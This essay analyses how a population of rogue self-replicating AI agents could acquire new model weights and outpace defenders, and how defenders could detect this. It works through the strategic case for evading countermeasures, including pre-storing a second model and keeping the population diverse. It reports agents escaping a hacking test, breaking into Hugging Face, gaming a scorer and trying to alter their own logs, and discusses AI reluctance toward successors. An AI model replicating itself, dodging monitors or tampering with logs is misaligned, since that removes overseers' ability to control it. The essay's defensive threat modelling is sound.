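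The tumour has taken up nuclear DNA as well. *Horizontal transfer of nuclear DNA in transmissible cancer* (Gori, Baez-Ortega and colleagues, 2025) examined 47 tumours and found a piece of foreign DNA 15 million letters long, well under 1% of the genome, in one branch from Nepal and India. The piece contains 11 fragments from six chromosomes. The tumour acquired it about 2,000 years ago, possibly by engulfing parts of a dying cell.

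Biologists still regard all these tumours as one lineage because nearly all of their DNA traces back to the founder dog. If they had only the mitochondrial tree, they would group some tumours with dogs that lived within the last few decades. The nuclear and mitochondrial trees are both accurate because they follow different parts of the cell.

Tracing the ancestry of agents that change models also requires two trees, one for their weights and one for their text. The weights contain nearly all of an agent's abilities, so an agent that keeps its notes and changes its weights resembles a tumour cell that has kept its mitochondria and replaced its nucleus. Few biologists would call that the same tumour. But the better tree for a defender depends on the purpose, because a weakness in the weights can be traced through the first tree and a plan written in the notes through the second.

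### Why an agent might refuse to hand over

An agent that can hand over to another model may still have a reason not to. Salib (2024), a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI with goals would often decline to make itself more capable because the successor might not share those goals. People worry about AI more capable than they are for the same reason. Salib uses words such as "goals" and "fear" as metaphors for how a capable agent would act, so the argument does not depend on AI having feelings.

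Salib's example is an AI whose training rewards it for making paper clips. It earns the reward by bending metal and learns to value the bending. It then trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting clips in moulds earns more and learns to value casting. The successor is better at making paper clips, but the original AI sees it as a waste of metal. The original could copy the reward exactly because it is code, but not its own learned goal, which is spread across billions of weights that it does not know how to read. It also could not count on undoing the mistake because, as Salib adds in a shorter version of the argument, the successor would want to preserve its own goals.

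Salib then ranks three abilities from easiest to hardest: recognising the risk, improving oneself, and making sure that the successor shares one's goals. If AI systems acquire these abilities in that order, they will recognise the risk first and put off improving themselves until they can remove it.

The argument concerns self-improvement, but it applies at least as well to downloaded models, which other developers trained for their own purposes. An agent could test a model before handing over to it, but a few tests would reveal little about how the model would behave over months without supervision.

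Copying itself exactly is safer for an agent than adopting new weights. Salib notes that copies have the same goals as the original, although they may become rivals if the goal refers to the agent itself, such as "maximise the metal that I bend". An agent that reasoned as Salib describes would usually prefer to copy itself, which would preserve the founder effect and help defenders.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, takes the opposite view: "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will," because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Salib accepts this but thinks the risk of a disloyal successor can outweigh the benefit. Whether an agent takes that risk will depend on how badly it needs to change.

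A rogue agent under attack could have a great need for new weights. Suppose the founder's weights have a 5% chance of surviving a countermeasure and another model has a 90% chance, but there is only a 20% chance that the other model would pursue the agent's goals. Those goals have a 5% chance of surviving if the agent keeps its weights and an 18% chance if it hands over to the other model. Handing over is the better choice unless a successor with different goals would be much worse than no successor.

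Salib's argument also applies unequally to the four uses of new weights. It is weakest for a second model used as a tool, because the founder's weights still control the system. An adapter is riskier because it changes those weights and could change the goals along with the skills. The argument applies fully to replacement, which is the change most likely to remove the founder's weaknesses.

It also requires an agent whose goals come from its weights. Many agents may simply follow their instructions. An agent instructed to use whichever model works best might change models as readily as it changes tools.

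### Instructions that outlast a model

If an agent's aims are in its text, they could survive a change of weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from March 2026, describes how this might work with OpenClaw, a popular and freely available program for running AI agents. A handful of text files, typically about 50 kilobytes in total, makes one OpenClaw agent different from another. The 18-gigabyte model in the earlier examples is 360,000 times larger. The agent sends its requests to a model that may be running on a company's servers.

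In the essay's example, a woman called Alice tells her agent to copy itself to a rented server. The agent copies its files there and starts a new instance overnight. Alice now has two agents with the same personality, although no one has copied any weights. If the company behind the model blocks the agents, they can switch to another model and keep their files. On this view, the files are the genome and the weights are more like a habitat.

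Text also avoids the compatibility problem, because agents that run unrelated models can exchange paragraphs. According to the essay, such agents can split and combine without the boundaries that separate species. Most edits to the text leave an agent working, since a language model can usually make sense of a clumsy sentence, whereas a single wrong letter in a gene can be fatal.

The essay describes these agents as less dangerous than models that copy their own weights, and compares them to computer viruses. As long as they rely on a company's model, the company can cut them off, so they are not a rogue population in the full sense. In March the essay described only the most sophisticated models as able to sustain long-running agents. By October that obstacle looked less likely to last, as Zhou and Freeman's estimate suggests.

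The personality itself is less certain to survive the move. Written aims are easier to check than learned ones, but they may not resolve Salib's worry about successors, because the new model has to interpret them. Given the instruction "keep the project running", one model might start copies on more machines, while another might ask the owner to pay the bill. Identical words can lead to different goals in different models, which is the same gap that separates bending from casting in Salib's example.

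Skills stored as text seem to carry over to a new model, as when the Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffold kept its advantage after researchers changed the model. Aims may carry over less well, because training gives a model lasting dispositions, such as refusing certain requests. Researchers could separate the influence of the instructions from that of the model by running two sets of instructions on each of two models. If behaviour followed the instructions across models, there would be a good case for tracing descent through the text, but if it followed the model, the persona would be mostly a label.

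### When every copy makes the same switch

Even a complete change of weights may not leave a population more varied. Suppose the thousand agents all start with the founder's weights and gradually switch to one new model. When a fraction p has switched, the chance that two randomly chosen agents run different models is 2p(1 − p), which corresponds to heterozygosity in biology.

| Share of agents that have switched | Chance that two agents run different models |
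|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 100% | 0% |

Variation rises until half the agents have switched to the new weights, then falls. By the end, the population is as uniform as it was at the start, but its agents share a new founder. The defender may need a new message, but one will probably still be enough.

The dog tumour shows the early part of this curve. 36 of the 539 tumours in Strakova and colleagues' sample had mitochondrial DNA from A1d1a, so for now these captures add to the tumour's mitochondrial variety. But the captures happened independently in places as far apart as Paraguay, The Gambia and India. If A1d1a kept displacing other types, tumours on different continents would end up with nearly the same mitochondria.

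Copies of one model could all switch to new weights much faster, since they tend to make the same choices and can share what they find. Differences that had built up in their scaffolds would survive the switch if each agent moved its own notes and instructions to the new weights. But if one successful agent sent all the others a complete package of weights and instructions, those differences would disappear, and the population would be even more uniform than before.

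A uniform population might stay ahead of its defenders by switching weights repeatedly, so that each countermeasure arrived too late, but a single countermeasure that arrived in time would wipe it out. If defenders had a one in ten chance of succeeding in each round, like the diseases in the earlier example, the population would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten rounds. If half the agents ran a second, unrelated model, and defenders had a separate one in ten chance against that, both halves would fail in the same round only 1% of the time. The population would then have about a 90% chance of lasting ten rounds, as long as the survivors could restore both halves between rounds.

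## How quickly new weights could be acquired and spread

A population that changes its weights to stay ahead of defenders has to finish the change before the next countermeasure arrives. The change has five stages:

1. Someone publishes a suitable model.
2. An agent downloads the file.
3. The agent finds a machine that can run the model.
4. The agent tests the model in its own scaffold.
5. Other agents adopt it.

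Downloading is the easiest stage to time and is seldom the slowest. Release dates give fairly good estimates of the wait before a download. Estimates for hardware, testing and adoption are much rougher because they rely on work that people did for other purposes.

### Waiting for a suitable model

A rogue agent can often acquire new weights without waiting for a new model to be released. A countermeasure that exploits a weakness in the founder's weights may fail against an unrelated model that was published a year ago and is still online. The agent has to wait only if it needs something that no published model offers, such as a new skill or immunity to a countermeasure that works on all current models.

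New open-weight models appear every few days. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists ten main releases in the three weeks from 27 January to 17 February. *Open-Source AI News* (Future AGI, 2026) counts nine in July up to the 27th, but four were updates or modified versions of earlier models. Bonsai 27B, for instance, is a compressed form of Qwen3.6-27B, so it would probably share many of that model's weaknesses. The other five were original models, or about one every five days.

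A large step up in ability takes longer. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released new versions of its Kimi model on 27 January, 20 April, 27 July and 4 November 2026, which were 83, 98 and 100 days apart. An agent that started waiting for the next Kimi model at a random moment between the January and November releases would have waited 47 days on average. The April version was part of a cluster of releases. *The April 2026 frontier-model wave* (alckasoc, 2026) counts eight flagship models, some open and some closed, in less than three weeks.

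Skills found only in closed models take longer still to reach the public. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the lag between a closed model reaching a given score and the release of open weights that match it. The lag was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 days for Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months.

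Defenders may get some notice before new weights are released. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot made the model available to customers online on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. During those 12 days, defenders could have tried their countermeasures on a model that no rogue agent could yet download.

### Moving the file

The transfer time depends on three numbers:

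time = number of weights × bits per weight / connection speed

A model with a trillion weights at 4 bits each takes up 4 trillion bits, or 500 GB. Transferring it over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes.

| File | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-weight model at 4 bits | 7 GB | 56 seconds | 9 minutes |
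| The 9-billion-weight founder from earlier examples | 18 GB | 2.4 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Trillion-weight model at 4 bits | 500 GB | 67 minutes | 11 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 3.5 hours | 35 hours |

The size of Kimi K3 comes from Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Moonshot AI's description of the model, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights in a 4-bit format, which would take up 1.4 TB. The actual file is 11% larger, probably because some parts of the model use more than 4 bits per weight. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights to process each token, which reduces computation, but an agent would still have to download all 2.8 trillion.

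The formula seems close enough for real connections, though they are rarely perfect. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a paper on training models across distant computers, reports that a new computer needs about 5 minutes to start with a 14 GB model at 400 megabits per second. The formula gives 4.7 minutes for transferring the model alone.

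The longest times in the table would also be unusual. A machine that can run Kimi K3 is probably in a data centre with a fast connection, while a household computer with a slow connection can run only small models. Most transfers would therefore take between a minute and a few hours.

Passing the file on takes longer, but not by much. If every agent that has the file copies it to one agent that doesn't in each round, the number of holders doubles each round and grows from one to 1,024 in ten rounds. At 1 gigabit per second, ten rounds take 9 minutes for the 14-billion-weight model and 11 hours for the trillion-weight one. At 100 megabits per second, the larger model would take 4.6 days. Agents that all download from a public hub can finish in the time of a single transfer if the hub can serve them all at full speed.

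People already distribute weights in a similar way. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a model on computers scattered across the internet. The project sent each new version of the model through a branching network of servers while the computers kept working, so the transfers did not delay training.

When copying is fast, a population stays varied only briefly. Half the agents have switched to the new weights after nine rounds, and the rest switch in the tenth, which makes the population uniform again.

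### Finding a machine and testing the model

If the new model fits on the machine an agent already uses, the hardware stage takes no time. But a machine just large enough for the founder cannot hold two models at once. The agent would have to shut down its own weights to try the replacement, or run the trial somewhere else.

A larger model needs a larger machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that a complete replication took 30 to 60 minutes, but the researchers had supplied the machines. They think finding suitable machines would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, and they did not measure how long it would take. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, likewise says that replicating a full language model is not like copying a small worm. The transfer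 times suggest that memory and processing requirements add more to the difficulty of replication than file size does.

A rogue AI that acquires new weights also has to get them running. Future AGI gives three dates for a release: the announcement, the day the weights become available, and the day standard software can run them. The gap between the last two can be short. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported one day after the release that Huawei had announced support for the model on its chips. Other models need adjustments first. One of July's releases came without the parts that process images, so the usual settings might not work. In the replication experiments, Qwen3.6-27B copied its weights in all 27 attempts that reached the copying stage, but it got the copy running in only 16.

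How long the tests take depends on how thorough the agent is. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model wrote 150 million tokens, or word fragments, to complete the ten benchmarks in a standard index. At about 77 tokens per second, a single copy running continuously would need more than 22 days. A hundred copies in parallel would need between five and six hours.

A rogue agent could use a much smaller test. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 299 independent trials in a row, so an agent that wanted to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1% would need about 300 successes in a row. At ten minutes per trial, that takes 50 hours if the trials run one after another, or half an hour if they are split among a hundred copies running in parallel.

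An agent cannot answer some questions faster by running more copies. To learn whether a new model still follows its instructions after a month without supervision, it has to wait a month. An agent with Salib's worry about disloyal successors would care more about this than about benchmark scores. It could compromise by moving a tenth of the population to the new weights and monitoring those copies, much as Future AGI advises companies to send a small share of their work to a new model first. That would slow adoption but keep the population varied.

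### Training the founder instead

A population could also change its founder's weights through further training, without downloading another model. This takes longer and so far gives worse results.

*PostTrainBench* (2026) measures how well AI agents can do such training. Each agent gets ten hours on one data-centre chip to improve a base model's score on one benchmark. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to be a useful assistant. The best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own finished versions. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 under the same limits.

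Agents do better with narrow goals. One trained a small Gemma model to score 89% on a test of using software tools, higher than the developer's version. A rogue population might therefore add a particular skill overnight. However, the agents in these tests were among the strongest available, and a small founding model training itself would probably do worse.

Some of the agents broke the test's rules by downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own work. A rogue population would have no reason to avoid downloading finished models.

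One advantage of training is that its results can be shared quickly. In the work on distant computers, an update to the 14 GB model was only 108 MB, about 130 times smaller, because each training step changes few of the stored weights. At 400 megabits per second, an agent could receive it in about two seconds. But the updated model would probably keep many of the founder's weaknesses.

### Tools, adapters and whole models

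Tools and code are the quickest to acquire. A 10 MB package downloads in under a second, runs alongside almost any model, and usually needs no new hardware.

Adapters are nearly as quick if one exists for the founding model. Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* describes BTL-3, an adapter that makes Qwen3.6-27B better at programming and using tools. A population founded on Qwen3.6-27B could try it at once, but one founded on a different model would have to find or train another adapter. An adapter that changed 200 tables of weights and needed 131,000 numbers for each, as in the earlier example, would take up about 52 MB.

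The transfer times in the table come from the formula, at a speed of 100 megabits per second. The testing times are guesses that assume suitable hardware.

| What an agent acquires | First transfer | Testing | Ten rounds of copying | Effect on the founder's weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, 10 MB | 1 second | Minutes to hours | 8 seconds | Usually none |
| Adapter, 52 MB | 4 seconds | Hours | 42 seconds | Small |
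| Unrelated model, 7 GB | 9 minutes | Hours to days | 1.6 hours | Large |
| Unrelated model, 500 GB | 11 hours | Hours to days | 4.6 days | Large |

The fastest acquisitions do the least to reduce the founder effect, so a population that gained a new tool every hour could seem to be adapting faster than it was.

Adoption could take much longer than copying the weights, because agents have to be in contact and agree to switch. If they never exchange files, the new weights can spread only when an agent that has them starts more agents. At one doubling every three days, a population that starts with one such agent would take a month to reach about a thousand.

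### How fast defenders respond

Intrusions into ordinary computer networks usually go unnoticed for days or weeks. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which covers the security company Mandiant's investigations around the world in 2025, reports that the median intruder was in a network for 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before. For espionage the median was 122 days.

Organisations are also slow to fix security flaws. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that, in a yearly study of data breaches, the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days. Organisations had fully patched only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws attackers are known to use.

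*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median of only 9 days from detecting a flaw to closing it. The two figures probably differ because one flaw can be on many machines, and an organisation has not fully patched it until it has fixed them all. Abbasi also finds that 35% of cases are still open four weeks after a flaw joins the list. Abbasi's employer, Qualys, sells software for this work and wants more of it automated, but it also supplied the study with more than a billion repair records. Those records suggest that defenders have not slowed down, while the number of cases grew from 69 million to 527 million in four years.

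An agent with suitable hardware could download, test and share a small model in two or three days. That is much shorter than the 14 days a typical intruder goes unnoticed or the 43 days a complete patch takes.

The worked example with 10,000 agents shows how such delays would affect a population already under attack. The population shrank by a fifth every 19 hours. If the agents switched to unaffected weights after two days, about 5,700 would remain. If they had to wait 47 days for the next flagship model, they would all be gone before its release.

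But these response times are for patches, which keep an agent out of a machine whatever weights it runs. New weights help agents against countermeasures that exploit the model itself, like the message that stops 95% of the agents. A defender could perhaps send such a message to thousands of machines in an hour, but nobody has measured how long it would take to find one that works and deliver it, and there has been no known rogue population to try it on.

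The time before detection also helps a population only if the population uses it to acquire new weights. An agent that sees no sign of trouble and prefers successors with its own goals may go on making exact copies for all 14 days. It would start looking for new weights only after the first message had stopped most of the others. A defender with a second message ready could send it that afternoon, before the survivors had finished testing new weights.

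A population that had already stored and tested a second model would be much harder to catch, and could switch to that model in about the time it takes to load a file into memory. Human criminals have begun to prepare in a similar way. Kutscher reports that groups who break into networks often pass their access to other groups, and that the median time for this handoff fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's software in advance.

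## Whether defenders would notice

A population that has already stored and tested a second model can switch to it within minutes, so defenders would have to detect the preparations. Someone who sees an agent download a model must also recognize that the agent belongs to a rogue population and be able to stop it. Defenders can succeed at one of these steps and fail at the others. In 2009 they knew how the Conficker worm fetched new code, and blocked much of it, without knowing who had written the worm. In July 2026 Hugging Face cut off a group of AI agents a week before anyone knew whose agents they were.

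### Who can see what

An acquisition leaves traces with several organisations, and each of them sees a different part.

| Who | What they can see | What they can't easily see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model host | Downloads from its own servers, with the account or network address | What the downloader does with the file | Further downloads, but not the use of existing copies |
| Network operator | How much data a machine exchanges, and with which addresses | The contents of encrypted traffic | Traffic to particular addresses |
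| Compute provider | Who pays for a machine and how hard it is working | Why the customer is running a model | The machine |
| Owner of an affected machine | Most of what is on the machine, given a reason to look | What other machines are doing | The machine |

The host can see a download more clearly than anyone else, but it can't see what happens to the file afterwards. If one agent downloads a model and the others copy it from one another, a thousand agents may have the file while the host's log shows only one download.

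Network operators could see that copying, but mostly just how much data was moving. A 500 GB transfer would stand out on a household connection, where it might take 11 hours, but a 7 GB model is no bigger than many games. The address at the other end may not help much either, because model hubs are popular sites with good reputations. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) makes a similar point about the July attack: traffic to well-known public services does not trigger alarms based on a site's reputation.

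Compute providers rent out machines for running open-weight models every day, and may notice an unpaid bill sooner than an unusual model.

The main difficulty is the number of legitimate downloads by people and their agents. Suppose a popular model gets a million downloads a month, 1,000 of them by rogue agents. A filter that catches 99% of the rogue downloads and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 990 rogue downloads and 9,990 legitimate ones, so only 9% of its alarms will be correct. A real filter would probably do worse, because a rogue agent and an ordinary programmer request the same file for the same purpose, to run it.

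A defender's response to an intrusion can itself look suspicious. When Hugging Face began investigating the July intrusion, the commercial models it tried refused to analyse the attack records because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's staff instead ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines. An outsider who saw a company lose control of some of its passwords and then start feeding attack code to a large open-weight model might think the intruder had acquired new weights.

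### Noticing the effect of new weights

Defenders who miss the download could still notice that a countermeasure has stopped working on some of the agents. In the worked example with 10,000 agents, the share unaffected by the countermeasure grew from about 1% at the start to about 10% after six intervals, or a little under five days. A defender who tested 20 agents at random would have an 18% chance of finding an unaffected one at the start and an 88% chance after six intervals. Finding one then would be a useful warning, because the unaffected agents do not become the majority until interval 12.

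However, the defender would need a way to sample the agents at random, and the agents that are easiest to find may not be typical. If the unaffected agents run on machines that nobody monitors, the defender could conclude from the sample that the countermeasure works perfectly.

Identifying the model may be fairly easy once responders have an agent's files. If the weights are an exact copy of a published model's, the checksums will match. If the agent has rounded or retrained the weights, the checksums will differ, and responders will have to compare the weights or the model's behaviour instead. Neither method reveals who started the agent or how many other agents there are.

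### Conficker

Conficker was a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another by itself. It infected millions of Windows computers and, like a rogue population, could acquire new code after it had spread. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, dates the first version to 21 November 2008. Four weeks earlier, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw the worm exploited, but many people had not installed it.

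Researchers noticed the worm at once. At the research institute SRI, the number of infected computers trying to get into a monitoring system rose overnight from about 3,000 an hour to 115,000.

Every day, each infected computer calculated the same list of 250 domain names and tried them in search of new code. The worm's author could calculate the list too, and needed to register only one name on it to reach the infected computers. But researchers soon worked out the formula and could register future names first, so that infected computers reached the researchers' servers instead of the author's. This also let the researchers estimate how far the worm had spread. They could not use the names to send out a cure, because the worm accepted only code that carried the author's digital signature.

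A second version appeared on 29 December with its own list, which brought the total to about 500 names a day. CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009) puts the cost of registering that many at thousands of dollars a day. According to Piscitello's *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010), a security company called Support Intelligence had been doing much of the registration at its own expense. Piscitello worked for ICANN, which coordinates domain names worldwide. On 3 February 2009, ICANN, security researchers and the companies that run domain endings such as .com met in Atlanta and agreed on a joint effort. ICANN waived its fees. By the time Microsoft announced the group on 12 February, its members had registered every Conficker name for the next ten days.

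Four days later, researchers found a version that could receive updates without a domain name. Another version followed in late February. From 1 April, it would generate 50,000 domain names a day under about 110 endings, most of them country-specific. Its copies could also pass code directly to one another.

Meanwhile, on 10 and 17 March, the defenders failed to register names that were on the lists. These were two errors in roughly 17,000 names since the February announcement, but they allowed more computers to upgrade. In all, nearly a million moved to the new version.

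The longer list mainly made the defenders' work harder. Each infected computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, up from 250, so if defenders had missed the same proportion of names as before, its chance of finding an unblocked one would only have doubled. The defenders, however, had a hundred times as many names to block, and had under three weeks to get help from more than 100 countries. Some of the organisations that run country-code domains would not act without a court order, and Piscitello notes that even a day's delay could weaken the response when the list changed daily.

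Most of them cooperated. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) reports that the group had more than 300 member organisations that November and was still blocking 50,000 domain names a day. But Piscitello concludes that this kind of blocking "does not scale".

The worm's author could still reach some computers. On 7 April 2009, a new version began installing fake antivirus software on computers that had the previous one. The new version was programmed to remove itself on 3 May. Most infected computers were still running older versions, though, which relied much more on the blocked names. Nearly all of the Rendon Group's interviewees thought the working group had kept the author from controlling the worm's network, and saw the failure to clean the infected computers as its biggest shortcoming. About seven million were still infected in October 2009. By June 2010, no one had publicly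 identified the author.

This fits Boudry's point that defenders have contained malware without eliminating it. It also shows that defenders can intervene in a channel for acquiring code as long as the channel stays the same. The author of Conficker was changing its channel within days of the group's announcement.

A rogue population that relied on a few large model hubs would give defenders far fewer places to watch than Conficker did. But blocking a popular model would cut off all its legitimate users, including investigators like those at Hugging Face. Blocking Conficker's random domain names did little harm because hardly anyone else wanted them.

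Conficker used digital signatures to ensure that it took code only from its author, whereas an agent looking for unrelated weights has to accept a stranger's work. Defenders might be able to exploit that by offering a model they had prepared, although they would have to keep ordinary users from downloading it too.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The July attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence so far of how long people can take to notice what AI agents are doing. The OpenAI agents that got out of a hacking test and into Hugging Face's systems were trying to pass the test, not acquire new weights. Hugging Face thought they wanted to steal the solutions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). METR and Redwood Research, which examined the records for OpenAI, found that the agents could already produce answers and mainly wanted to learn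 how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept their answers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives most of these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue |
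| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI leads staff to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
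| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |

Hugging Face cut the agents off less than two and a half days after they first got into its production systems, whereas the typical intruder goes unnoticed for 14 days. OpenAI took nine days from the break-in to recognise the agents as its own, and 55 days from the first observation in May.

The delay occurred even though there were signals. In June, staff correctly traced the alert to the agents but did not think it serious enough to stop the test. In July, they repaired the service the agents had taken over, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise what the message board meant. According to noze, something similar happened at Hugging Face, where several security systems raised alerts that were not given enough priority for anyone to see the whole attack as it unfolded. Hugging Face credits AI-assisted sorting of its alerts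 with eventually exposing the intrusion. If experienced staff can see agents misbehaving and let them continue, they could also mistake a rogue agent's download for routine work.

Attributing the intrusion was harder than detecting it. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it did not know whether the agents were running a company's hosted model or an open-weight one. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The companies connected the intrusion to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because of the intrusion, and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server. Each company had part of the evidence, and with a rogue population there might be no cooperative company to supply the rest.

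OpenAI could stop the agents comparatively easily because their weights were on its own servers, whereas nobody could shut down copies on strangers' machines that way. Even with this control, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, then found another version running and shut it down on 29 July.

Defenders may take longer to notice an acquisition of new weights than these delays suggest, because downloading one public file would leave far fewer traces than the attack did. Schneier quotes a count of about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days, and Forlini reports that 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages.

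On the other hand, OpenAI has since improved its monitoring. It now uses AI to check its models' written reasoning and actions during training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying result. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the system relies on OpenAI running the models and being able to read their reasoning, so it would not detect anything about an open-weight model on a private machine.

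Monitoring tools can also be at risk. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors. Evidence from outside an affected machine, such as a network operator's records, may therefore be more reliable than evidence from the machine itself.

### Lineage records and signatures

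Rana and Singh want developers to keep lineage records for their agents. These records would make some acquisitions easier to recognise. Under the same proposal, developers would sign each variant so that they could revoke it later, and an independent party would log risky uses of tools.

A digital signature lets anyone check that a file came from a particular developer and has not changed since. Revoking the signature warns anyone who checks it to stop trusting the file, but a rogue agent that wants a revoked adapter can ignore the warning.

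Records could still help by clearing innocent users. Suppose that 90% of the legitimate downloads in the earlier example came with a valid record, and the host exempted those downloads from the filter. The filter would then flag about 1,000 innocent downloads instead of 9,990, and half of its alarms would be correct instead of 9%. This assumes that rogue agents could not use other people's records. The July incident makes that doubtful, since the agents did some of their work through the accounts of real Hugging Face users.

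The incident provides better support for independent logging. OpenAI found that some agents tried to alter records of their own actions, but none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors read. Logs that an agent can't alter are worth having even if nobody reads them until something goes wrong.

Rana and Singh would also forbid agents from obtaining cloud computing on their own. If developers complied, a compute provider would have more reason to question an agent that tried to rent a machine without a person's approval. Today, such an agent might well be working for someone like Alice in the OpenClaw example.

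All these duties fall on developers, and they are considerably weaker when weights are public. Once thousands of people have a model, its developer cannot recall the copies or require anyone to record what they do with them. A rogue population could add an adapter or merge two models without the change appearing in anyone's records.

Records of published files would still be useful. An adapter's record lists the base model it was made for, and attacks on a base model often work on its modified versions. A defender who found a published adapter on a rogue agent would know which countermeasures to try first, even if the agent had kept no records.

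## What limits the gain: the agents' skill and the models on offer

An agent can download a model without anyone noticing and still gain nothing from it. It may be unable to install the model or judge how good it is, or the model may be worse than the one it already has. The most capable agents have the least to gain, because the strongest models are not public.

### Installing a model

The first tests of replication divided the process into separate tasks. RepliBench (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers four areas: obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, running them on new machines and staying there. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families. This standard is generous, since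 an agent that succeeds in 7% of its tries would meet it. RepliBench also scores the tasks separately, so it does not show whether an agent could do them all in a row.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 put models' success rate on its self-replication tests at 60%, up from 5% in 2023. AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously and cautioned that the improvement was limited to controlled, simplified environments.

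Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process in March 2025, in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They put 32 models in the same scaffold and told each one to copy itself into a separate container, which behaves like another computer. The researchers supplied the login details but left out some of the necessary software, so the agents had to work out what was missing. A trial succeeded if, at the end, the copy was running and could respond.

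Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten trials. Qwen2.5-32B succeeded seven times, and Qwen2.5-14B, which can run on a personal computer, succeeded three times. With so few trials, the smaller model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 60%, and a model that failed every time might still have a true success rate of up to 25%.

These agents copied their own weights. In earlier tests by METR, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, agents installed a different and much weaker model, either GPT-J or Mistral-7B. Pan and colleagues considered this less dangerous because the installed model could not replicate further. But external acquisition requires installing a different model, so the earlier tests are more relevant in that respect.

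Palisade Research, the group behind *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, set a harder task in May 2026. The agent also had to break into the machine it was copying to. The researchers had given that machine one easy flaw and no defences, and they told the agent where to find it. Four Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models had no access to theirs, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. (The number before the B is a model's size in billions of weights.)

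| Model | Weights installed | Working replicas, excluding refusals | Rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
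| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0% |

The Claude runs show how quickly the skill of installing another model can improve. Opus 4.5 got the Qwen weights onto the new machine in 32 runs but produced a working model in only 6 of them. Opus 4.6, released three months later, produced a working model in 29 out of 35.

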